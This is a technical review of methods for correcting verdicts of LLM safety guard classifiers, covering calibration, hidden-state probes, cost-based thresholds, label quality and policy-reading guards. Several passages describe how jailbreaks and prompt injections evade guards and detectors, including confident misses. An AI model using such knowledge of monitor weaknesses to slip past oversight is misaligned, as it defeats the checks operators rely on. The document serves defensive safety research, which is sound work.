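The easiest way to look for wrong verdicts is to use the classifier's confidence score, which the classifier computes anyway. The item's text is also easy to use, since a word-counting model can process it without access to the classifier. Hidden states take more work and require access to the classifier's internals, so they are worth using only if they reveal errors that the score and the text don't.

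### How reliable is the confidence score?

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error for prompts (0.144), and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses (0.114). Llama-Guard-3 averaged 0.161 for prompts and 0.240 for responses. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, so their scores leave little room to distinguish doubtful cases.

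Jailbreaks made the confidence scores less reliable. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349. Calibration also depended on which LLM had written the response. On the same adversarial dataset, Llama-Guard-3's ECE was 0.171 for responses from Qwen and 0.365 for responses from Koala. Replacing the main LLM may therefore change how likely the classifier is to be right at a given score, even if the classifier stays the same.

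Part of the problem is that guard models judge the prompt when they should be judging the response. Liu and colleagues replaced each response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama-Guard-3 gave these empty responses an average "safe" probability of 63% after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones.

They also tried repairs that don't involve retraining. Temperature scaling divides both verdict logits by a constant, T, chosen on labelled data. With the logits from the first section's example (2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe"), T = 2 moves the probability of "unsafe" from 0.27 to 0.38. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but only by 0.005 to 0.033, and it raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, runs the classifier on a content-free input, such as a space, and divides each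 verdict's probability by its probability on that input to remove any built-in bias toward that verdict. On prompts, it lowered the average ECE for five of six models, by at most 0.029, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241.

Temperature scaling, like Platt calibration, does not change the order of the scores, so a classifier that is more confident in a wrong SAFE verdict than in a correct one will still be more confident in the wrong one after scaling.

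Some newer guard models are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.043 for an image and text guard that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling reduced this to 0.015. A guard that reasons in writing before its verdict did much worse, because 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

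*Safety Reconstructed* reports that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the models it compared, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard had a much higher ECE and made more errors with over 90% confidence. A retraining method in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) cut the ECE of the older Llama Guard models by 35 to 40% on the BeaverTails dataset, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 0.23.

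### A good average can conceal confident misses

Overall ECE can be low even when errors in a small group are large, as the previous section showed for UNSAFE verdicts. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows this for three small detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or email so that an LLM reading it will follow them. One detector, Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million parameters, had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of documents, some containing hidden scams or misinformation. On the attacks alone, its ECE was 0.907, so it gave the average attack only about a 0.09 probability of being an attack.

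The overall ECE is far below the 0.907 measured on attacks because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks. Weighting 0.907 by that share gives 0.065, so attacks account for roughly all of the overall ECE. If attacks were ten times rarer, the overall ECE would be close to zero even though the detector would be just as wrong about them.

Biswas's headline result is weaker evidence. Whenever a detector missed at least ten attacks in a test, its average confidence that the missed attacks were safe was at least 0.99. But Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts, which put the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the detector's confidence that it is safe always exceeds 0.97. Most of the result therefore follows from the choice of threshold, which doesn't affect the ECE on attacks.

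A score can be informative even when its threshold is badly placed. Biswas also asked a general-purpose LLM whether documents contained an injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For one type of attack, this score had an AUROC of 0.909, but the classifier missed 80% of the attacks because the threshold came from a different kind of prompt. An operator with labelled data could fix this by learning a new threshold, without using hidden states.

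### The score and the hidden state under one protocol

Sandoval and Topcu tested how well that simpler fix works. They trained a version of RCV whose probes received only the classifier's score. This score was the probability of "unsafe" for Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, and the harm cost for Beaver. They kept the same labels, data splits, calibration method and rule for reversing verdicts, and still used a separate probe for each verdict group. The table gives averages over ten runs.

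| Dataset and classifier | Adherence, uncorrected | Adherence, score | Adherence, hidden state | Caught share, score | Caught share, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.926 | 0.224 | 0.703 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 0.906 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.059 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 0.787 | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.699 | 0.806 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.943 | 0.099 | 0.346 |
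| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.031 | 0.291 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.445 | 0.546 |

The hidden-state probe has a higher caught share than the score-only probe in every row. Sandoval and Topcu note that the score-only probe's adherence is at most 5.1 points lower, and say it recovers much of the adherence. But Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard already had most of that adherence before any correction. Correcting with the score adds 1.2 points for Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF and essentially nothing in the other three rows for these two classifiers.

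The gap between the two probes looks small in adherence because missed unsafe items are a minority of all items. If about half of the PKU-SafeRLHF items are safe, which fits the chance agreement of 0.50 between the judge and the human labels, Llama-Guard-3 misses roughly 112 unsafe items per 1,000. The score-only probe catches about 25 of these and the hidden-state probe about 79. The 54 extra catches add only about 5 points to adherence, but they are nearly half of all the misses. By the same rough calculation, both versions block about 40 safe items per 1,000, so the hidden-state probe doesn't catch more simply by blocking more.

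The score-only probe catches so few misses because the classifier was confident in many of its wrong SAFE verdicts. Suppose 700 SAFE verdicts have an "unsafe" probability close to zero, and 35 of them are misses. A calibrated score-only probe assigns all 700 the same 0.95 probability of being correct, so it reverses none of them. Finding the 35 requires information that distinguishes them from the other 665. That information could come from evidence about a policy rule the classifier never learned, such as the rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request.

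The output of a logistic regression on a single score moves in only one direction as the score rises, so within each verdict group the score-only probe acts as a cut-off. Correcting SAFE verdicts with it is much like lowering the classifier's threshold. This works fairly well for Beaver, whose misses apparently include many items that score just below the threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score alone raises Beaver's adherence by 9.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the hidden state. For an operator with labelled data, this adjustment is a good first step because it takes very little compute and works without access to hidden states.

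A probe that takes thousands of hidden-state values as input is more likely to learn chance patterns than one that takes a single confidence score. The results on new prompts from the same datasets show that the extra information outweighs that risk.

### Do probes learn harm or surface patterns?

A probe could also succeed by detecting wording or format that happens to accompany harmful items in its training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts do this. They trained standard classifiers on the last-layer hidden states of seven LLMs with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using up to 500 malicious prompts from one dataset and up to 500 benign prompts from another.

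The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but much less accurate on malicious prompts from other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one pair of datasets recognised 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. Another probe, trained on a different malicious dataset, recognised 7.5% and 15%. Using larger LLMs did not improve these results.

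Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. Naive Bayes models, which use only counts of words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84 to 100% on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. Next, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in the malicious prompts with harmless words but keep the structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

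Individual words had a similar effect. The false positive rate was 40 to 80% on benign questions that used alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

When prompted directly to judge whether prompts were malicious, three of the LLMs were right at least 96% of the time on each of four datasets. The probes evidently failed to extract the information that the LLMs could use. The training data made this more likely because all benign prompts came from one source and all malicious prompts from another, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the label.

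*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on a larger scale, with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across four LLMs, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from features of the LLM's internal state 96.6% of the time. Common remedies, such as reweighting the training examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap.

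Using datasets that contain both classes doesn't solve the problem. When Fomin considered only such datasets, excluding one that was almost entirely malicious, the gap was still 12.5 points. PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix both contain safe and unsafe items, so an RCV probe can't infer the label from the source, but it can still learn features that predict errors in one dataset and not in others.

### How RCV compares with a text-only model

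Sandoval and Topcu responded to this objection with a control that used only the text of the prompt and response. They represented each item by TF-IDF features, which give a high weight to words or character sequences that are frequent in the item but rare in the collection. The features covered up to 50,000 words and word pairs, and up to 50,000 sequences of three to five characters. As in RCV, a logistic regression for each verdict group estimated whether the verdict was correct.

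Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the text-only model caught 6.6% to 55.8% of the missed unsafe items, while the hidden-state probes caught 29.1% to 80.6%. The smallest gap in any combination was 21.6 percentage points. Sandoval and Topcu tuned the penalty on large weights for the hidden-state probes but used a fixed value for the text-only model. Tuning might have helped the text-only model somewhat, but probably not enough to close a gap that large.

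The text model, which counts words and character sequences, found more of WildGuard's misses than WildGuard's own confidence score did. Even the text model's lowest caught share, 0.066, is higher than the score's 0.031 and 0.059 for WildGuard. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, the score did better, catching 0.699 while the text model caught at most 0.558.

The control shows that the hidden-state probes use more information than word counts, but not that a guard model's hidden states are the best source of that extra information. A small language model fine-tuned on the same text and labels would be a more demanding comparison because it could use word order and context.

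The larger limit is generalization, because Sandoval and Topcu trained and tested the text model and the hidden-state probes on items from the same dataset. Wang and colleagues also compared probes with naive Bayes on familiar datasets, so the text-model control addresses that part of their objection for the task of estimating correctness. But their main finding was that probes failed on unfamiliar datasets, and beating a text model on familiar data doesn't address that. Training the RCV probes on PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluating them on WildGuardMix, which the same judge has already labeled under the same policy, would test this directly.

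### Harm probes on unfamiliar benchmarks

Other studies of unfamiliar data give less extreme results than Wang and colleagues found. Their probes predict harm rather than correctness, but the results are relevant to RCV because the two targets are equivalent among inputs that received the same verdict. A correctness probe has an additional weakness because the classifier's mistakes may follow a different pattern in new traffic.

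In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained harm probes on nine LLMs with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven safety benchmarks. When all the benchmarks were represented in training, the best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941, and probes that combined all layers reached 0.955. When the test benchmark was left out of training, the averages fell to 0.842 and 0.898. In this held-out test, the single-layer AUROC ranged from 0.751 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts, to 0.975 on XSTest, and was 0.870 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

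These probes may have held up better than those of Wang and colleagues because they were trained on six varied benchmarks instead of one pair of datasets. The studies also use different measures, accuracy and AUROC, and only accuracy depends on the decision threshold.

How the probe draws its boundary also affects how well it works on unfamiliar benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson used a simpler method than logistic regression for agent records, scoring new items along the line between the average safe and average unsafe hidden states. Combined across layers, this method had a lower AUROC than logistic regression on familiar benchmarks, 0.911, but fell only to 0.889 on unfamiliar ones. Sim and Park also measured how far apart each method placed safe and unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each class. On average, the logistic regressions retained only 43% of their training separation on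 a new benchmark, while the averaging method lost none.

RCV uses logistic regression on a single layer, the combination that lost the most in these tests. Sandoval and Topcu could instead use the averaging method within each verdict group, though they would lose some accuracy on familiar traffic. The benefit depends on whether correctness behaves like harmfulness in this respect.

### The target of the probe and the meaning of its scores

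A probe can also fail because its training labels don't capture what the operator needs to know. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied scores computed from an LLM's internal signals before it answers a prompt. They based their main score on attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens, and trained it to detect harmful intent. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and disguised as jailbreaks.

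Disguising the requests raised the share that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27% and lowered the score's AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the disguised requests, the score usually ranked the successful ones below the failures, with an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success. This estimate is based on only 27 successes, as labelled by Llama Guard 3. A second automated judge found 14, but the AUROC was the same. When Luo and colleagues trained on success labels instead, the same internal features predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930. The hidden states therefore contained information about success that the original score didn't capture because it was trained on different labels.

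RCV avoids this mismatch. Its labels record whether a verdict agrees with the operator's policy, and the classifier processes the response as well as the prompt, so the probe doesn't have to predict whether an attack will work.

RCV is more vulnerable to another problem they found: probabilities and thresholds can become unreliable while the ranking is still useful. On familiar prompts, the harmful-intent score had an AUROC of 0.985 and an ECE of 0.045. On WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts, the AUROC was still 0.850, but the ECE rose to 0.366. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

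Platt calibration on the original data, the method that RCV uses, recovered most of the lost performance. It raised F1 on WildJailbreak to 0.667, close to the 0.678 that the best possible threshold would give. But it made the probabilities less well calibrated on prompts that had been translated out of English and back, raising the ECE from 0.041 to 0.171. An operator can't tell which outcome to expect without labelling some of the new traffic.

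The type of model that converted the internal signals into a score also mattered. On familiar prompts, logistic regression performed about as well as boosted decision trees, with an AUROC near 0.98. On the shifted sets, its average AUROC fell to 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the trees, although a flaw in one set of translations lowered both averages.

If unfamiliar traffic raises the estimates for wrong verdicts above RCV's threshold of one half, RCV keeps those verdicts, and the operator is no worse off than with the classifier alone. If it lowers the estimates for correct verdicts below the threshold, RCV replaces those correct verdicts with wrong ones.

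## How many errors does reversing doubtful verdicts correct?

RCV reverses a verdict when the estimated probability that it is correct falls below a threshold, so an item judged SAFE is blocked and an item judged UNSAFE is passed. Sandoval and Topcu use a threshold of one half for both kinds of verdict. If the probabilities are calibrated, each reversal is then more likely to be right than wrong. Reversing 100 verdicts that each have a 0.7 probability of being wrong should correct about 70 errors and introduce about 30, for a net gain of 40 correct verdicts.

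### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold of one half suits an operator who considers both kinds of error equally bad. For other operators, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. Let c_miss be the cost of passing an unsafe item, c_block the cost of blocking a safe one, and e the estimated probability that the verdict is wrong. Correct verdicts have zero cost.

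Keeping a SAFE verdict has an expected cost of e·c_miss, because the item is unsafe with probability e. Flipping it has an expected cost of (1 − e)·c_block. Flipping is therefore cheaper when

e > c_block / (c_miss + c_block).

For an UNSAFE verdict the costs trade places, and flipping is cheaper when

e > c_miss / (c_miss + c_block).

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, both thresholds are 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the thresholds are 0.2 for SAFE verdicts and 0.8 for UNSAFE ones. Applying these two thresholds is equivalent to blocking an item whenever p(unsafe) is above 0.2.

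When some errors matter more than others, the decision with the lowest weighted error can be one that is usually wrong. Suppose letting an unsafe item through counts four times as much as blocking a harmless one, and take 100 SAFE verdicts with e = 0.3. Keeping them lets about 30 unsafe items through, for a weighted error of 30 × 4 = 120. Flipping them blocks about 70 harmless items, for a weighted error of 70. The rule therefore flips all 100, even though adherence falls by about 40 verdicts. An operator who weights errors this way should judge the system by total weighted error instead of adherence.

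Calibration also has to hold near the chosen threshold. Suppose verdicts with an estimated error probability of 0.25 are wrong only 15% of the time. The rule would flip them, although the expected loss per verdict would be 0.85 for flipping and only 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 for keeping. The low average calibration error in the RCV study doesn't rule this out, since most verdicts could have scores far from the threshold. The results below all use a threshold of one half.

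### What the flips changed

Adherence rose for all three classifiers on both datasets, in every one of the ten runs. The table gives averages.

| Dataset and classifier | Adherence before | Adherence after | Caught share | Over-block rate before | Over-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.864 | 0.926 | 0.703 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.383 | 0.120 | 0.067 |
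| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 0.787 | 0.920 | 0.806 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.923 | 0.943 | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.291 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 0.898 | 0.933 | 0.546 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Reversing doubtful verdicts reduced errors by a net 19% for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, the smallest reduction, and 62% for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest. For Llama-Guard-3, the net reduction was 46% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 26% on WildGuardMix.

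Over-blocking, the share of safe items that are blocked, rose in three of the six cases. Beaver had the largest increase, from 1.8% to 8.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and its rate also rose on WildGuardMix, from 0.5% to 2.8%. Llama-Guard-3's rate rose on PKU-SafeRLHF but fell on WildGuardMix. WildGuard's rate fell on both datasets.

The caught share counts the unsafe items that the classifier missed and RCV blocks, but not the unsafe items that the classifier blocked and RCV releases. The published rates allow a rough estimate of both. The judge's agreement figures imply that about 45% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items and 82% of the WildGuardMix items are safe. The next table uses those shares to convert the results into counts per 1,000 items.

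| Dataset and classifier | Misses before | Caught | Newly released | Misses after | Over-blocked before | Over-blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 114 | 80 | 4 | 38 | 22 | 36 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 40 | 15 | 13 | 38 | 54 | 30 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 205 | 165 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 43 | 15 | 7 | 36 | 34 | 21 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 37 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 31 | 21 |
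| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 98 | 53 | 0 | 44 | 4 | 23 |

For Beaver, and for Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, RCV removed most of the misses but added some over-blocking. For WildGuard, it mainly removed over-blocking. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RCV caught 38% of WildGuard's misses but released nearly as many unsafe items, so the total number of misses hardly changed.

Sandoval and Topcu call the catches "strictly additive" because the classifier alone recovers none of the items it passed. But the correction also releases blocked items, some of which may be unsafe, so the total amount of unsafe material that gets through may not fall. An operator who cares most about misses should check recall after correction, and could raise the threshold for releasing blocked items, to 0.8 for example, or never release them automatically. Either choice would give up some of the reduction in over-blocking.

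These are averages, and the flip rule doesn't limit how many correct verdicts it reverses. A method from outside moderation could add such a limit. In *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study models that must work with part of their input missing, such as a heart-trace classifier that receives only a few of its twelve leads. Their system constructs a corrected prediction, scores how likely it is to help, and applies it only if the score passes a threshold. They choose the threshold by conformal risk control, which uses held-out labelled data to bound an error rate.

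To apply the method to RCV, the operator would set aside n labelled items that were not used to fit or calibrate the probes, and choose a limit α on the share of all items whose correct verdict RCV may reverse. For each candidate threshold, the operator would count how many correct verdicts in the held-out set RCV would reverse (k), and accept the threshold if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. With 1,000 items and a limit of 2%, k can be at most 19. The operator would then use the most permissive accepted threshold.

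The guarantee holds even if the probe's scores are poor, though RCV would then flip fewer items. But it limits harmful flips as a share of all items, not as a share of flips. If RCV flips 4% of items and the limit is 2%, half of the flips could be harmful. The guarantee also requires live items to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning both come from the same mixture of traffic, and drift breaks that condition.

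### Whose judgement the corrections follow

Adherence in these tables means agreement with GPT-5-Nano, the judge whose labels also trained the probes. To see whether the gains extend to other judgements, Sandoval and Topcu scored the same corrected verdicts against the labels that came with the datasets, which they call human labels. They did not change the probes or the threshold.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with dataset labels before | After | Judge's own agreement |
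|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.892 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.920 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 0.813 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.930 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.930 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

Agreement rose in four cases and fell in two, both on WildGuardMix. The fall was tiny for Llama-Guard-3, but WildGuard's disagreements rose from 1.3% to 4.3% of items.

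Sandoval and Topcu explain both the rises and the falls by how often the judge itself agrees with the dataset labels (last column). If RCV copied the judge on every item, its verdicts would agree with the labels exactly as often as the judge's do. Agreement should therefore move towards the judge's level, whether the classifier starts above or below it. It did so in 48 of 50 runs across the five cases that started with a measurable gap. WildGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF started almost at the judge's level and stayed there.

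Reversing doubtful verdicts can raise a classifier slightly above the judge's own level, as it did for Beaver on WildGuardMix, which started below that level and finished at 0.938. One likely reason is that a probe learns the regular patterns in its training labels more easily than isolated mistakes. Consistent with this, items where the judge and the dataset labels differ made up a smaller share of the flips than of all the classifier's disagreements with the judge. However, a systematic mistake by the judge is also a regular pattern, so the probe would learn it along with the policy.

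A poor judge can thus make a good classifier worse while the measured adherence goes up. Suppose an operator's judge agrees with human reviewers on 85% of items. Llama-Guard-3 starts at 0.892 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so correcting it towards this judge would probably lower its agreement with people. To detect this, the operator needs to have people label a sample and compare both the classifier and the judge with their labels. With 400 items, an agreement rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a small difference would take a larger sample.

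### How human are the human labels?

The largest fall in the table is weaker evidence against RCV than it seems, because most of the WildGuardMix labels came from GPT-4. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labelled the model-written responses in the training set. When the team checked 500 of these labels, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether the response was harmful for 82% of items. In the test set, three people labelled each item and the majority decided. *Trust The Typical* (2026) gives the same description of the two sets.

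Sandoval and Topcu took 1,709 of their 11,708 WildGuardMix items from the test set and about 10,000 from the training set. GPT-4 labelled the training items, so about 85% of the labels in this comparison are not from human annotators. WildGuard was also trained on those labels, which helps to explain its starting agreement of 0.987. RCV moved WildGuard away from GPT-4's labels and towards GPT-5-Nano's, but the result doesn't show whose labels people would prefer. Scoring the test-set items separately would give a clearer answer.

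Even the fully human labels are uncertain. The three annotators in the WildGuard test set had a kappa of only 0.50 when judging whether a response was harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators disagreed with the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts, changing some from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe. They changed labels from safe to harmful more often on prompts written to disguise their intent (18.7%) than on direct ones (7.0%). Those labels are for prompts, not responses, but they suggest how much careful readers can disagree about this material.

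The PKU-SafeRLHF labels also combine human and AI judgements. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used more than 28 annotators alongside AI labelling, which they say made the labels more consistent. Under their guidelines, the label depends on whether the response neutralises the risk in a harmful prompt. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to the same dataset, the labels that changed were mainly for neutral, factual answers that could still help someone do harm. The paper attributes these changes to systematic differences between the two policies, not to random noise.

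The same applies to the RCV re-scoring, because the dataset labels don't necessarily follow the operator's clause against agreeing to help with a harmful request. If they don't, some of the judge's disagreements with the labels are correct applications of a different policy. An operator could settle the matter by having people label items under its own policy, which the study didn't do.

### Can RCV add a rule that the classifier never learned?

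The clause about agreeing to help also tests whether RCV can impose a new rule, because only one of the three classifiers, WildGuard, had been trained on it. The judge recorded which rule each unsafe item broke, so Sandoval and Topcu could compute recall separately for the added clause and for the rules the classifiers had already been trained on.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the recall of Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver was about twelve points lower on the added clause than on familiar rules. RCV brought each classifier's recall on the clause to within 1.8 points of its recall on familiar rules. On WildGuardMix, RCV also raised recall but did not close the gap. WildGuard's recall on the clause was already 0.91 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and RCV did not measurably improve it.

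Most of this improvement would have occurred without any special sensitivity to the clause. Suppose recall is 0.80 on familiar rules and 0.68 on the new one, and RCV catches 70% of the misses on each. Recall then rises by 14 points to 0.94 on familiar rules and by 22 points to 0.90 on the new rule, which gains more only because it had more misses to catch. The gap shrinks from 12 points to less than 4.

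To separate the two effects, Sandoval and Topcu compared the share of the clause's misses that were caught with the share of other misses that were caught. For Beaver, the two shares were equal within the margin of error on both datasets. For Llama-Guard-3, the clause's share was 7 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF but 9 points lower on WildGuardMix, though the margin of error on the WildGuardMix difference just includes zero. The only sign of extra learning about the clause therefore comes from one classifier on one dataset.

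The operator still gets better enforcement of the new rule, whatever the mechanism. But the clause is an easy test. An assistant that agrees to help with a crime is usually replying to an obviously harmful prompt, so general signs of harm would point to many of the same items. A rule against giving investment advice would be a harder test, since its violations don't look harmful. Training a second set of probes on labels that ignore the clause would also show how many of these items RCV catches without examples of the rule.

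### Other ways to impose a policy

An operator with thousands of labelled items could also use them to fine-tune the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu object that fine-tuning requires the model's weights and a GPU, and risks making correct verdicts wrong. But an operator who can read the hidden states usually has the weights too, and the computing time is modest. A light fine-tune of Llama-Guard-3 on 480 items took about six minutes on one GPU, so the 7,400 training items from PKU-SafeRLHF might take an hour and a half.

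RCV's clearer advantage is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. The operator can switch off the correction to restore the old verdicts, or serve several customers from one classifier with a small pair of probes for each policy. Fine-tuned guards can adapt poorly when the policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard scored 100 on one of five image policies, 42 on another and 0 on the other three. Another guard, QwenGuard, rejected content that the policy allowed.

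The RCV study did not compare its probes with a classifier fine-tuned on the same labels and scored on the same items. It fine-tuned a classifier only once, after a drift alarm. The gains in adherence therefore show that labelled examples of the operator's policy are useful, but not that probes are the best way to use them.

Adding a second filter is simpler and can catch misses, but it can't undo a wrongful block if the application blocks whatever either filter flags. Two filters that each block 4% of safe items would together block 7.8% if their mistakes were independent. Each new filter also applies its own policy, learned from labels that someone else chose.

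*LiSA* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer labels. The guard stays fixed, and users report its mistakes. The system turns these reports into written policies, some broad and some for narrow cases, and looks up the relevant ones for each new input. If none applies, the guard's verdict stands. The system learns only from the kinds of mistakes that users notice and report, and users have little reason to report a harmful answer they wanted.

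### Guard models that read the policy

Guard models that take the written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, need no labelled examples from the operator. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when there are too few examples to train a good classifier, when the subject matter is subtle, or when label quality matters more than speed.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of the items and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal system. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.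 On ToxicChat, the larger model had an F1 of 79.3 and the smaller 79.9, both between the scores of Qwen3Guard's two modes.

Detailed policies are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. Policies at the first level have about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that models could not have learned in training. The model has to identify every rule the conversation breaks, typically five to seven, and no others. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did so.

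| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the exceptions relevant to it, gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 2% to 42% at the second level, so its main difficulty was combining many rules, not understanding each one. Asking separately takes 16 to 33 calls per conversation, which few operators could afford on all their traffic. These percentages also can't be compared with RCV's adherence, because naming exactly which six rules were broken is far harder than giving the one-word verdict that RCV corrects. A guard that misses one of the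 six would still block the item.

The accuracy of the plain verdict varies by guard and by benchmark. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave several guards a user-written policy and asked whether a conversation or an agent's actions violated it. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on a fixed set of categories, found only about 2% of the violations on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom rules. Supplying a policy to a conventional guard is evidently not enough to make it follow the policy. DynaGuard, which was trained for custom policies, was right on 80.1% of DynaBench items but only 64.1% of items in AdaptiveSafety, the dataset introduced with AdaGuard. AdaGuard's own 4-billion-parameter model did better on AdaptiveSafety (89.3%) than on DynaBench (71.8%).

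Each guard did best on the benchmark that came with it, much as probes do best on familiar datasets. *UniGuard* (2026) similarly reports that adding policy examples from one benchmark to the training data raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but changed its scores on two others only slightly.

A guard may also give the right verdict without relying on the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took unsafe conversations and deleted from the policy only the rules each one broke, so the correct verdict became safe. DynaGuard changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose LLM half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator who deletes a rule from such a guard's policy can't assume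 the guard will stop enforcing it.

Written reasoning helps but takes time. Li and colleagues trained a model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps instead of in words, which made it about eleven times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Their model averaged 84.5% accuracy on benchmarks like those in its training data.

RCV already depends on a model that reads the policy, since GPT-5-Nano does this when it labels the training items. The probes in effect reproduce the judge's decisions with much less compute. If the policy changes, the operator has to run the judge over the stored items again and refit the probes, though the refitting needs only an ordinary processor. A policy-reading guard skips that step but has to process the policy for every live item. The choice depends on how often the policy changes, how much traffic there is, and which system makes fewer errors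 under the operator's policy. Nobody has published that error comparison for RCV.

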